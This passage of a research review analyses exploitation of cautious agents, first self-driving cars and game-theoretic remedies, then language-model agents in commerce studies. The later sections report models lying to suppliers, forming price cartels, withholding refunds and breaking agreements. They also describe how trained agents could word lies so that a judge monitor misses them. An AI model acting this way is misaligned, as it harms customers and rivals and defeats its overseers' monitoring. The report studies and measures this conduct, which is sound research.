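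The agent then plays ten episodes against the new opponent and trains a model to reproduce the recorded actions, to stay hard to distinguish from the group, and to win against the agent. Meanwhile, the agent trains against the model. Keeping the model similar to the group discourages the agent from relying on one opponent's quirks, and training the model to win exposes weaknesses that the agent may develop as it adapts.

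Shen and How tested the method on two simulated robots, a swimmer and a four-legged "ant". Two agents control different parts of each robot's body, and one earns reward for moving it forwards, the other for moving it backwards. While the agent using the method adapted to a fixed opponent, a second opponent kept training to exploit that agent.

In the table, adaptation is 1 for an agent that trains directly against the fixed opponent and 0 for one that trains only against the group. These values are reversed for robustness against the second opponent.

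| Opponent model | Swimmer: adaptation | Swimmer: robustness | Ant: adaptation | Ant: robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three aims | 0.50 | 1.01 | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| Without staying close to the group | 0.67 | −0.92 | 0.76 | −0.60 |
| Without trying to win | 0.52 | 1.07 | 0.48 | 0.25 |

The full method kept at least half the benefit of adapting and most of the robustness. Without the link to the group, the agent adapted somewhat better but became more exploitable than an agent trained directly against the fixed opponent. The aim of winning made little difference for the swimmer but a large one for the ant.

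These scores probably overstate the method's performance, because Shen and How chose its settings using results against both test opponents. As with the touchdown robots, a stronger opponent might also do much more damage, and the method sets no upper limit on the agent's losses.

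## When caution is exploited, and rules that prevent it

An agent can be exploitable because it is careful, not only because it plays badly, as the opponents in those poker experiments did. At the merge, a driver who goes only a quarter of the time keeps the collision rate at or below 25%, whatever the other driver does. Each driver can follow this rule or ignore it and always go. Each table cell lists driver 1's payoff, driver 2's payoff and the collision rate.

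| | Driver 2 is careful | Driver 2 always goes |
|---|---|---|
| Driver 1 is careful | 2.75, 2.75; 6% | 1.25, 3.5; 25% |
| Driver 1 always goes | 3.5, 1.25; 25% | 2, 2; 100% |

Two careful drivers earn 2.75 each, while two aggressive ones earn 2 each. But a driver who is careful alone does worse than if they were aggressive too. Whatever the other driver does, switching from careful to aggressive raises a driver's own payoff by 0.75 and lowers the other's by 1.5.

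When only one driver is careful, the pair still complies with the common limit, and the outcome is one of the many equilibria under it. An inspector who counted only collisions would miss that one driver exercises all the restraint while the other gets most of the benefit.

### Chicken and commitment

These payoffs leave out damage, so when the other driver goes, a driver would rather crash and get 2 than yield and get 1. If damage lowers each driver's payoff from a collision by more than 1, the merge becomes a game of chicken, in which each driver wants to do the opposite of what the other does.

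In chicken, the driver who can commit first wins. Driver 2 does best to yield if it is sure that driver 1 will go, but it can go at no risk if it is sure that driver 1 will yield. A car known to brake for everybody has in effect committed to yielding, so other drivers can safely go first and it loses.

Suppose driver 2 loses an amount $D$ in a collision, and driver 1 goes with probability $p$. As with a penalty on collisions, driver 2 yields only if $p$ is above $1/D$. To make driver 2 yield, driver 1 has to go more than 1% of the time if $D = 100$, and more than half the time if $D = 2$.

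A safety limit restricts this threat. Against someone who always goes, a driver with a collision limit of $d$ can go with probability at most $d$, which deters only rivals who would lose more than $1/d$ in a crash. For example, a driver with a limit of 25% deters only rivals who would lose more than 4, and a driver with a limit of zero cannot deter any rival.

### Models and experiments with people

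Millard-Ball (2018), in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, applied game theory to crosswalks. His model suggests that pedestrians will be able to step out with impunity because autonomous cars avoid risk. One advantage is that this could encourage neighbourhoods designed for walking. But according to UC Santa Cruz, his university at the time, the model also suggests that the cars' slow progress through towns could hold back their adoption.

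In an example from *Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians* (Şahin, Hemesath and Boll, 2022), a pedestrian gains 1 by crossing in front of a car that yields, loses 1 by waiting and loses 1,000 by crossing when the car doesn't stop. Crossing is then worthwhile only if the car yields more than 99.8% of the time. The pedestrian therefore has no reason to wait for a car that always stops, but a driver who fails to stop once in 400 encounters is enough of a deterrent.

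Both models assume that pedestrians know how the car will behave. Şahin and colleagues created this situation in virtual reality. They asked 36 people to cross a busy road to deliver pizza and told them that automated cars would always stop but human drivers might not. Participants crossed in front of an estimated 73% of automated cars, but only 26% of cars with human drivers. They could also signal to a human driver, who then stopped half the time. When the analysis included only the human drivers they had signalled to, the rates were almost equal (71% for automated cars and 72% for human drivers). People who signalled had probably already decided to cross, which may explain part of the change. Still, the result suggests that participants were taking advantage of the low risk rather than the machine as such.

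Other experiments do suggest that people treat machines differently. In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) ran nine experiments with economic games and found that participants expected AI partners to be as cooperative as humans but exploited them more. A follow-up, *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, found that this pattern does not hold in every culture.

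### What happens on real roads

Observations of traffic are more realistic but harder to interpret. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) uses recordings made by Waymo's self-driving cars to compare 706 occasions when a human driver cut in front of a Waymo with 3,172 when one cut in front of another human driver. The median gap was 7.6 m in front of a Waymo and 9.6 m in front of a human driver. The difference remained among cars travelling at similar speeds.

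Some drivers may deliberately exploit Waymos' caution. Others, as Alhuraish and colleagues point out, may simply have learned that Waymos brake reliably, in which case a shorter gap is a reasonable response. Waymos also leave more room in front, which may make cutting in easier.

There is little sign in the data that drivers took extreme risks. Gaps of less than 5 m were rarer in front of Waymos (9%) than in front of human drivers (14%). Drivers who cut in were typically about 7 km/h faster than the Waymo, compared with 4 km/h faster than a human driver. Because they were pulling away, they needed less space. In more than 90% of the Waymo cases, the gap was not shrinking when the other car entered the lane.

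Waymo has since made its cars less deferential. In *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025), Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management, said the company had been trying to make them "confidently assertive". He called this necessary for expanding in San Francisco and said overly passive cars disrupt traffic. His statement supports the claim that excessive caution has drawbacks, but not that exploitation caused the change, because he did not blame bullying by other drivers.

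The article also includes anecdotes, such as an illegal U-turn and a car that accelerated as soon as a pedestrian passed in front of it. These anecdotes show that people noticed a difference in the driving, but not how much risk it added. Waymo reported 91% fewer crashes involving serious injury than human drivers, but this figure does not separate the old driving style from the new one.

Tesla lets users choose how assertively their cars drive themselves. EVXL's *NHTSA Investigates Tesla’s ‘Mad Max’ FSD Mode After Drivers Report Routine Speeding* (2025) quotes release notes that describe higher speeds and more frequent lane changes in the "Mad Max" profile. Claims Journal (2025) reported that the US road-safety regulator asked Tesla for information about the profile roughly a week after its release.

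Exploiting a car's caution can also harm its passengers. 404 Media's *Men Harassed A Woman In A Driverless Waymo, Trapping Her In Traffic* describes two men who stood in front of a car to keep it from moving while they asked the woman inside for her number. This is a single incident. A more assertive car would hardly have helped, since it still couldn't have driven at the men.

### Yielding less predictably

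A car could yield most of the time but not always. Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, tested this with a model called Sequential Chicken. A pedestrian and a vehicle approach a crossing point, and on each turn both choose between slow and fast. The program works backwards from the crossing point to find an equilibrium for every pair of positions. Each becomes more likely to slow down as they get closer. The chance that neither has yielded becomes very small but never reaches zero, which keeps the threat of a collision credible.

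In the experiment, 27 people each made 20 crossings in front of a small autonomous vehicle with a top speed of 0.2 m/s. The pedestrian won 57% of the conflicts and the vehicle 43%. No pedestrian was hurt. The model fitted the pedestrians' behaviour best when a collision was set to be only as bad for them as losing three seconds, whereas the vehicle's strategy was based on a figure of 100 seconds. People are harder to deter when they have less to lose. If driver 2 lost only 3 in a collision at the merge, driver 1 would have to go more than a third of the time to deter them.

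The low figure may reflect the slow speeds and the safety operator on board, who could stop the vehicle at any moment. The operator made three emergency stops, and all three pedestrians said afterwards that they had been testing the operator on purpose. The operator's presence therefore prompted the behaviour that the vehicle's strategy was meant to discourage. Soni and Fox also did not test a vehicle that always yielded, so their results can't be used to measure how much difference the randomness makes.

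The main objection to this remedy is that somebody may test the threat, and the car then has to hit them or give up the threat. Soni and Fox suggest a milder threat, in which the car comes uncomfortably close to people without hitting them.

Another option is to yield only under certain conditions. Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop For Pedestrians In Crosswalks?* reports that Waymo said its cars look for signs that a pedestrian intends to cross and may not stop if cars in the next lane don't. The columnist who had tested them objected that California law requires cars to stop for anyone in a crosswalk. Where the law requires a car to yield, it can't lawfully bargain over who goes first.

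### Answering in kind

Drivers who meet repeatedly can reward each other's caution. Suppose driver 1 yields at first, then copies whatever driver 2 did at the previous merge. If driver 2 goes once, it gains an extra 1. At the next merge driver 1 goes, and driver 2 earns 1 by yielding instead of the usual 3. Going is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of another meeting is below one half. The same threshold applies if driver 2 goes every time.

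But driver 1 can't carry out this threat within its collision limit. If driver 2 always goes, driver 1 can go only a quarter of the time, so driver 2 still earns 3.5, more than the 3 it would earn if both yielded. A safe punishment therefore has to lower the rival's payoff by some means other than a crash.

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, designed one that costs time. If $b(\pi_1)$ is the rival's best response to the agent's policy $\pi_1$, the agent solves

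$$\max_{\pi_1} V_1(\pi_1, b(\pi_1)) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_2(\pi_1, b(\pi_1)) \le \theta.$$

It maximizes its own payoff while keeping the rival's at or below $\theta$. The name comes from Stackelberg games, in which one player commits to a policy and the other responds.

The team tested the idea in an online game with a one-lane bridge, where the car that started closer had the right of way. Participants earned 13 cents a round, minus a cent for every two seconds they took. In the control group, the self-driving car always backed off if a participant forced it to. In the punishment group, a car that had been bullied took the bridge first in the next round and drove so slowly that the participant could earn no more than 2 cents. Among participants who bullied the car at least once, all 16 in the control group did so again, compared with 17 of 31 in the punishment group. The car also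 honked, which may explain part of the effect.

Without the cap on the rival's payoff, the self-driving car's best policy was to take the bridge first every time, even when the participant had the right of way. The ability to commit protects a careful agent, but it can also lead that agent to exploit its rival.

Reciprocity is harder on real roads, where most drivers never meet again. A fleet of cars could share records of aggressive drivers, but it would have to identify them reliably and judge who had the right of way. Driving slowly to punish one driver also delays everyone else behind the car.

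An agent may earn cooperation even from strangers if it doesn't seem willing to cooperate whatever they do. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, people played ten rounds, each with a different partner, and exchanged messages before each decision. They cooperated with fair artificial agents about as much as with other people, but less with agents that consistently cooperated.

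### Fault, fines and charges

A rule-maker can change the payoffs so that a careful agent no longer has to defend itself. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes this as the inverse of the usual problem in game theory, because the designer starts with the desired behaviour and looks for a game that produces it.

Fining both drivers for each collision, the most obvious change, does not restrain driver 2 if driver 1 always yields, because there are then no collisions to fine. A fine above 1 can therefore leave one driver always going, with a payoff of 4, and the other always yielding, with a payoff of 1 (see the section on pricing). The fine needed to restrain an aggressive driver also rises as the other driver becomes more cautious.

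Assigning fault settles who has to give way. Suppose one driver has priority and only the other pays a fine for a collision. If the fine is above 1, the only equilibrium is that the driver with priority goes and the other yields. If each driver has priority half the time, both earn 2.5 on average. However, a driver with priority has no reason to avoid a crash that it could easily prevent, unless the rule also covers its conduct. Simple tests of fault, like the comparison of closing speeds in the touchdown game, may also fail to account for how a collision happened.

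A charge on the risky act works differently. If every driver who goes pays $\tau$, whether or not there is a collision, driver 1 earns

$$3 + (1-\tau)p - 2q.$$

With $\tau$ above 1, yielding is better whatever the other driver does, so both drivers yield and earn 3 without colliding or paying the charge. If $\tau$ is even slightly below 1, both still go every time.

The rule-maker may also want to let urgent trips through. A charge of 2 for going, equal to what the other driver loses, makes ordinary drivers yield but still lets through anyone who would gain more than 2. If two urgent drivers meet, they may collide, so the charge would also need to reflect that risk.

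The charge is more reliable than the collision fine because it leaves only one equilibrium. *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks* (2026) lists multiple Nash equilibria as one obstacle to finding good incentives by gradual adjustment. *The Game Changer Problem* (2026) studies how to change a table of payoffs so that the desired outcome is the only equilibrium. It also warns that an attacker who can change the payoffs could use the same method to control the players.

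| Remedy | Result at the merge | What someone must observe |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable yielding | Deters a rival whose loss from a crash exceeds $1/p$ | The rival must know how often the driver goes |
| Reciprocity | Both can earn 3 if they are likely to meet again | Each driver must recognise the other and know what it did last time |
| Fine above 1 on both drivers | One may earn 4 and the other 1 | The rule-maker must see collisions |
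| Fine above 1 on the driver at fault | The driver with priority earns 4 and the other 1 | The rule-maker must see collisions and know who had priority |
| Charge above 1 on going | Both earn 3 | The rule-maker must see every decision to go, even when nothing happens |

Risky acts are harder to penalize than collisions because they are more common and often leave no evidence. A camera can catch cars that run a red light, but charging cars for cutting in too closely would require measuring the gap at every lane change. The rule-maker also needs someone to charge. According to Bindley, police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn in September 2025, but California police could not yet ticket a car without a driver.

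### Calculating a toll in a Markov game

Charges can also enforce limits in games with many steps. Li, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Tolling for Constraint Satisfaction in Markov Decision Process Congestion Games*, consider a very large population of drivers who each plan a route through a Markov decision process. The more drivers choose an option, the less rewarding it becomes. Let $y_{tsa}$ be the share of drivers who take action $a$ in state $s$ at time $t$, and let $r_{tsa}(y)$ be their reward. The planner wants to keep $g(y) \ge 0$, where $g$ could be the unused part of a cap on traffic past a school. The method has four steps:

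1. The planner constructs a potential $F(y)$ whose slope with respect to each $y_{tsa}$ equals the reward $r_{tsa}(y)$. Without tolls, selfish drivers settle where $F$ is highest.
2. The planner finds the highest value of $F$ that also satisfies the limit and the rules for how drivers move between states.
3. This calculation also gives the limit's Lagrange multiplier, $\tau^*$.
4. The planner adds $\tau^*\,\partial g/\partial y_{tsa}$ to each reward. The addition is a toll if the action uses up the limit and a subsidy if it helps to meet it.

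Li and colleagues prove that the drivers' equilibrium under the new rewards satisfies the limit. The proof requires $F$ to be strictly concave, which guarantees a single equilibrium, and $g$ to be concave. Because drivers plan ahead, a toll in one place also changes earlier decisions that might lead there.

Suppose drivers choose between a street past a school and a bypass. If a share $x$ of them use the street, their reward is $10 - 4x$, and the others get $8 - 2(1-x)$. Without a toll, the rewards are equal when two thirds of drivers use the street. Suppose the planner wants no more than 40% there. At $x = 0.4$, the reward is 8.4 on the street and 6.8 on the bypass, so the street needs a toll of 1.6 to make them equal. Drivers then have no reason to switch, and the cap holds without anyone ordering them to respect it.

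In a large population, even a fine on collisions can have a single equilibrium. Suppose many drivers meet at random at the merge and can't tell each other apart. With a fine of 2, going is worthwhile only while fewer than half of them go, so half of them go and the collision rate is 25%. One driver can always go and the other always yield only if the two have recognisable roles. Visible sensors on its roof make a self-driving car recognisable, so drivers can treat it differently from everyone else.

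Li and colleagues tested tolls and subsidies on simulated ride-share drivers in Seattle. One aim was to keep a minimum number of drivers downtown, so the test shows control over where drivers go but not over accidents. The planner in this test also has to know how rewards depend on congestion. In *Online constraint satisfaction for Markov decision process congestion games* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2019), the planner finds the lowest sufficient toll without knowing this. While the planner searches, the limit holds on average, apart from errors that arise when drivers don't fully reach equilibrium, so individual rounds may still break it.

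With only a few agents, each one's behaviour affects the whole system, and the planner may need to charge them individually. In *Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2026), each agent's tax or subsidy depends on the shared state and its own action, so the planner has to observe both. In *A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design* (2026), the planner minimises a social cost that depends on the agents' behaviour and the payments. If harm is only one term in that cost, the planner penalises harm without setting a limit on it.

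## Language-model agents competing for profit

Companies now give commercial work to agents built on large language models, neural networks that learn from huge amounts of text. Such an agent acts mainly by writing. It emails a supplier, places an order or changes a price, then reads the result and decides what to do next. Its performance measure may be profit, votes or attention, and any harm falls on customers, rivals or the public. Harmful acts such as misleading sales pitches are much harder to count than cars driving past a school.

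### Why these harms are hard to write as a cost

The guarantees in the earlier sections start from a cost function. That function is easy to evaluate for a collision, which a sensor can detect, but harder for a message, because the harm depends on facts outside the text. For example, "Another supplier offered me a dollar a can" is ordinary bargaining if it is true and deception if it isn't, so scoring it requires the sender's records as well as the message.

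Prices raise a similar problem, because their safety cost depends on what the sellers wrote to each other, perhaps weeks earlier. Two sellers who independently decide to charge $2.50 are competing lawfully, but if they agreed on that price beforehand, they have formed a cartel, even though customers pay the same. A designer could include the sellers' whole correspondence in the state, but then almost no state would occur twice, and an algorithm would have little data to estimate the safety cost.

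However, a safe action is usually available, so the main obstacle is measurement. A seller can refuse to join a cartel or leave out a doubtful claim, whereas a driver on a motorway may have no harmless option.

Researchers often use a second language model as a judge, and these judges make mistakes. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) compared a judge's labels with a researcher's for 50 emails between trading agents. The judge caught four of the seven bad emails and wrongly flagged one of the other 43. At those rates, an honest agent would get about 2.3 flags per 100 emails, so it would exceed a budget of one flag per 100. With a budget of ten flags per 100, an agent could send about 14 bad emails per 100 and stay within it. An agent trained against this judge could also meet its budget by wording its lies so that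 the judge missed them.

### Training on an audience's approval

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, measured what happens when a model learns to please an audience. They used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and three tasks. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. Training had three steps:

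1. The model wrote two messages from the same source text, with its reasoning before each one.
2. GPT-4o-mini, another language model, played 20 audience members with different personalities. Each wrote down some thoughts and chose a message.
3. The model trained on the message that the majority preferred, which made similar messages more likely in future. In a version called text feedback, it also learned to predict the audience's thoughts.

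El and Zou then tested the models on 1,024 new source texts per task. They used GPT-4o to detect misconduct by comparing each message with its source and looking for specific problems, such as claims that contradicted a product's description. Human evaluators checked this method's accuracy.

The table gives the results for text feedback. The win rate is how often the audience preferred the trained model's message to the original model's, so 50% means no improvement.

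| Task and model | Win rate after training | Misconduct measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
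| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Misconduct usually rose with success, but not always. Llama's social media posts became more popular but contained less disinformation. Qwen's sales pitches hardly improved, yet misrepresentation in them rose by about 40%. Populist language in elections and encouragement of harmful behaviour on social media rose for both models.

Many of the increases are small in absolute terms. The abstract of *Moloch's Bargain* reports a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, which is about three more deceptive pitches per thousand. The 6.3% gain in sales reported alongside it came from a different training run, in which Llama was trained without text feedback and misrepresentation rose by only 5.7%. The increase in Qwen's disinformation on social media is more serious, at about 31 posts per thousand.

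The simulated audience reflected human taste to some extent. When people compared sales pitches from the two versions of Llama, they preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56%. But both messages in each training comparison came from the same model, so the experiment shows the effect of pressure to please an audience, not of competition with a rival. Real rivals could make matters worse by exaggerating too, or better by exposing false claims.

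### Agents that rewrite their own strategies

An agent can also adapt by rewriting its own instructions, without any change to its neural network. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested this with agents that bid for contracts in 50 invented scenarios. Each of the two bidders had a private profile listing its true abilities, costs and timetable. GPT-4o played the client, which saw only what the bidders said. In a separate role, GPT-4o also saw the private profiles and identified deceptive claims afterwards.

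After a session, the agent reviewed what had happened and revised its strategy once. The table shows the results when the agent had received neither permission to deceive nor guidance on honesty.

| Model | Contracts won, before | Contracts won, after | Turns with deception, before | Turns with deception, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6% | 48% | 64% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% | 36% | 54% | 70% |
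| Grok 4 | 10% | 40% | 36% | 48% |
| Qwen3-Max | 8% | 44% | 52% | 68% |
| Kimi K2 | 2% | 32% | 44% | 56% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4% | 20% | 40% | 60% |

All six models deceived more after the revision, though even before it each made at least one false claim in 84% or more of its sessions. Wins multiplied while the share of deceptive turns rose by only 12 to 20 percentage points, so the agents probably also learned to bid better in other ways.

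Much of this deception looks deliberate. Ying and colleagues examined the agents' written reflections and found that Gemini had explicitly chosen to deceive in 80% of turns and Qwen in 60%.

### A year of emails between vending agents

Bidding sessions are short, and the agents in them have no lasting business to protect. Vending-Bench, a test by the AI safety company Andon Labs, runs for a simulated year. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and a vending machine. It finds suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it, negotiates by email, sets prices and handles complaints. The agent's instructions state that only its final bank balance counts.

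In Vending-Bench Arena, the multi-agent version of Vending-Bench, several agents run vending machines at the same location and compete for the same customers. They can see each other's prices, send private emails and trade, but each has its own score.

Li and colleagues analysed 2,583 emails between agents in 20 Arena games involving 13 models. The agents' instructions neither encouraged nor prohibited deception and collusion. They classed an email as misaligned if it contained a threat, manipulation, a proposal to coordinate retail prices or divide up customers, or a factual claim contradicted by the simulator's records or the email's own text. An agent could change its own prices or pool orders with a rival without being flagged. A proposal to form a cartel counted even if it had no effect, because competition law treats the agreement itself as the offence.

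One language model sorted the emails, a program checked their factual claims against the simulator's log, and another judge looked for intent in the agents' reasoning. This method classified 12.6% of emails as misaligned, with at least one in every game. Judges from two other companies gave rates of 11.5% and 10.4%. About 65% of the misaligned emails contained false claims, and about 21% involved collusion.

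Li and colleagues then tested which conditions predicted misaligned emails. In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means such emails were more likely under that condition.

| Condition | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The other agent had recently sent a misaligned email | 1.65 | 1.25 to 2.18 |
| The sender was low on stock | 1.58 | 1.09 to 2.29 |
| Another 30 days had passed | 0.90 | 0.84 to 0.96 |
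| Both models came from the same company | 1.12 | 0.74 to 1.68 |
| The sender's revenue was falling | 0.85 | 0.28 to 2.45 |

Under the first ratio, a 10% chance of a misaligned email would become about 15%. The ratio stayed above 1 when the team compared each agent only with itself, so differences between agents do not fully explain it. The result for low stock was weaker when other judges labelled the emails. The data on revenue covered only 196 emails, too few to rule out a large effect in either direction.

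The team ranked 12 of the models by solo profits, as a measure of capability, and found almost no correlation with their rates of misaligned email (−0.07), but with so few models the true correlation could lie anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5. Stronger models were also no more likely to target weaker ones. Rates of misaligned email ranged from 3.5% to 38.1%, and models from the same company often differed more from each other than the company averages did.

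The study compared the models' solo and competitive runs on operating results, such as profit and survival, but not on misconduct, so it doesn't show whether competition increases misconduct. The 12 models earned an average of $1,447 in the Arena and $3,076 alone. Nine earned less with competitors and three earned slightly more. Price competition by itself could explain the drop in average earnings.

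### Lies or mistakes?

Many of the false claims may have been mistakes rather than lies. Of the 218 misaligned emails with available reasoning, the main judge found clear intent in only 33, and in none of the 131 it had classed as false factual claims. The agents made 137 false claims about payments, all of which they could have checked against their bank records. In 73% of these cases, the agent had read the records within the previous simulated day.

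But the judge saw only a summary of the agent's reasoning, so it could have missed some intent. Another 69 emails had passed as acceptable based on their text, although the reasoning showed that the agent knew they were misleading.

Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School, who also studied the Arena games, reached a firmer conclusion. According to the Harvard Gazette (2026), he said that the misconduct his team observed, such as withholding refunds and colluding on prices, was deliberate and served to maximise profit. This is compatible with the findings of Li and colleagues, since most of the cases in which they confirmed intent involved collusion. A price agreement is harder to make by accident than a payment error.

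### Cartels and broken deals

Agents repeatedly agreed on prices in the Arena games of 2026. In February, Futurism reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a cartel. In April, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 beat Claude Opus 4.7, which had lied to suppliers and denied refunds. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described GPT-5.5's tactics as clean, though he had an interest in the result.

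The next Claude model, Opus 4.8, behaved better but earned less. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that it still joined cartels, though less often than its predecessors. Claude Fable 5 reversed some of this progress. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes five games in which only Fable 5 initiated price collusion. Opus 4.8 accepted its invitations and GPT-5.5 never did, but Fable 5 still finished behind both.

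In a separate set of business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in nine of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in four. A difference that large would arise by chance about one time in ten if the models were equally inclined to collude. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8, and each email was more than twice as likely to be about coordinating prices.

Fable 5's reasoning referred to the games as simulations, which limits what they can show about real markets. It called price-fixing unethical and illegal "even in a simulation", but later considered presenting an agreement as market stabilisation. It also reasoned that it could skip a customer's refund because customers were part of the simulation. An agent might behave better if it believed real people would lose money, or worse if it had more to gain.

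Reece (2026), summarising a TechCrunch article, describes a game in July in which GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 were all buying drinks for $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14 once the others had agreed.

Each seller can earn more in the short run by breaking the agreement. Suppose 300 customers a day buy the cheapest bottle and split evenly among three sellers when prices are equal. While all three keep the agreement, each earns $65 a day by selling 100 bottles at a margin of 65 cents. If one undercuts the others by a cent, it earns $192 a day by selling 300 bottles at a margin of 64 cents, until the others respond.

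The example also shows how a badly chosen cost function can backfire. Sol's broken promise hurt its rivals but saved each customer a cent. A penalty for breaking promises would have protected the cartel, and customers would have paid more.

In September, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that none of the three new models had colluded, though all three had lied to suppliers. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about 30 times and rejected it each time, whereas Opus 5 had proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games.

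Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text available to the model or the model's reasoning showed that it had made up the false one. In one solo run, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that these were its previous distributor's prices. In another, it was paying $1.35 per soda but claimed to be paying $1.00, and the new supplier matched the false price. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had never paid for, while xAI's Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments and refused most refunds.

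The table separates Arena balances from solo scores. Balances from different rounds aren't comparable, because the rivals changed.

| Model | Round | Average Arena balance | Average solo balance | Collusion in the Arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | About $7,400 | $9,619 | Proposed a price floor, then undercut it |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | About $7,000 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined cartels in all six games |
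| Kimi K3 | July | About $3,200 | — | Agreed to the price floor |
| GPT-6 Sol | September | $10,530 | $14,428 | None |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September | $8,094 | $9,235 | None |
| Grok 4.7 | September | $7,930 | $10,537 | None |

The July Arena figures come from TechFeed, which also reports that the agents knew their rivals were AI systems but not which models. Some press reports confuse Arena scores with scores from solo runs. For example, Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) puts Opus 5 first in the July contest with $11,182, but that was its average when it ran alone, and it finished behind Sol in the Arena.

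Andon Labs also tests agents in real commerce, and its experience with real vending machines shaped Vending-Bench 2. In its *Make Me a Million-Bench*, agents come up with their own businesses and compete to make the most real profit, so deception could harm actual customers. One business, Same Day Funeral Programs, had made two sales and lost $503 by December 2026.

### Remedies and what they cost

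El and Zou report that misconduct increased even when they explicitly instructed the models to stay truthful, so the simplest remedy, telling agents to behave, is not enough when training rewards persuasion. Because the vending agents had no such instruction, their misconduct shows what they do by default when told to maximise profit, but not how well a ban on lying or collusion would work.

Ying and colleagues ran the bidding experiment once with explicit permission to deceive and once without mentioning deception. After the agents revised their strategies, those with permission won an average of 41% of contracts and deceived in 76% of turns, compared with 37% and 63% for those without it. As a rough estimate, withholding permission lowered the share of contracts won by four percentage points, but deception remained common.

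Ying and colleagues also told some agents to favour truthful strategies when they revised. Gemini then won every contract, so the guidance did not prevent success, but it's doubtful whether the guidance made agents more honest. Deceptive turns fell to around 40%, while Gemini and Kimi made 5.3 to 5.4 distinct deceptive claims per session, compared with about 3.7 without guidance. The agents apparently made more deceptive claims in fewer deceptive turns. Ying and colleagues interpret the higher figure as a sign that honesty takes more rhetorical effort, but by their own definition it counts deceptive claims.

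Honest strategies also seemed to transfer less well than deceptive ones. In nine new scenarios, Qwen won 67% of contracts with a strategy it had developed under honesty guidance and 100% with one it had developed under guidance to deceive. Nine scenarios are too few to estimate the difference reliably.

Li and colleagues suggest monitoring agents more closely when they are low on stock or have recently received misaligned emails, and making agents check facts before stating them. They tested neither idea, and checking alone may achieve little. When an agent had just made a relevant check, 44% of its claims were false, compared with 29% otherwise. The gap was no longer statistically significant after the team controlled for the type of claim and the model. Agents may check more often in complicated situations.

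A more basic weakness of asking agents to report their own deception is that, in the bidding study, the reports were least reliable for the agents that most needed monitoring. Agents that had revised their strategies freely or with guidance to be honest identified all their deceptive behaviour when asked. After guidance to deceive, Gemini identified only 67% of its deceptive behaviour and Qwen 70%.

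None of these experiments fined agents for misconduct, so none measured the cost of penalties. The judge's error rates allow a rough estimate. Suppose a lie to a supplier saves an agent $50, and a rule-maker fines every email that the judge flags. Lying raises the chance of a flag from 1 in 43 to 4 in 7, so the fine has to exceed $91 to remove the gain. An honest agent would then pay about $2 per email in mistaken fines. At 33 emails a year, the average in the Arena games, that is about $70 a year, or 5% of the average profit there. These figures rest on only seven bad emails, and a supplier's own emails could provide better evidence of a lie.

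Training might change behaviour more deeply, but the evidence on how much it reduces profit comes from comparing versions of a model. Opus 5.5 stopped colluding, and in solo runs it averaged $1,947 less than Opus 5. A solo run has no rivals to collude with, so stopping collusion can't have directly caused that drop. Opus 4.8 also behaved better and earned less than Opus 4.7, but it may have been worse at handling suppliers who tried to cheat it.

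Other comparisons point the opposite way. GPT-6 Astra, which according to Andon Labs never lied, had the highest solo average, at $15,515. GPT-6 Sol earned about 50% more than GPT-5.6 Sol, but it was the first GPT model that Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers. Newer versions differ in general ability as well as honesty, so these scores can't isolate the effect of good conduct on profit. Measuring that effect would require running the same model against the same rivals with and without a remedy, and recording its profit and the harm it caused.
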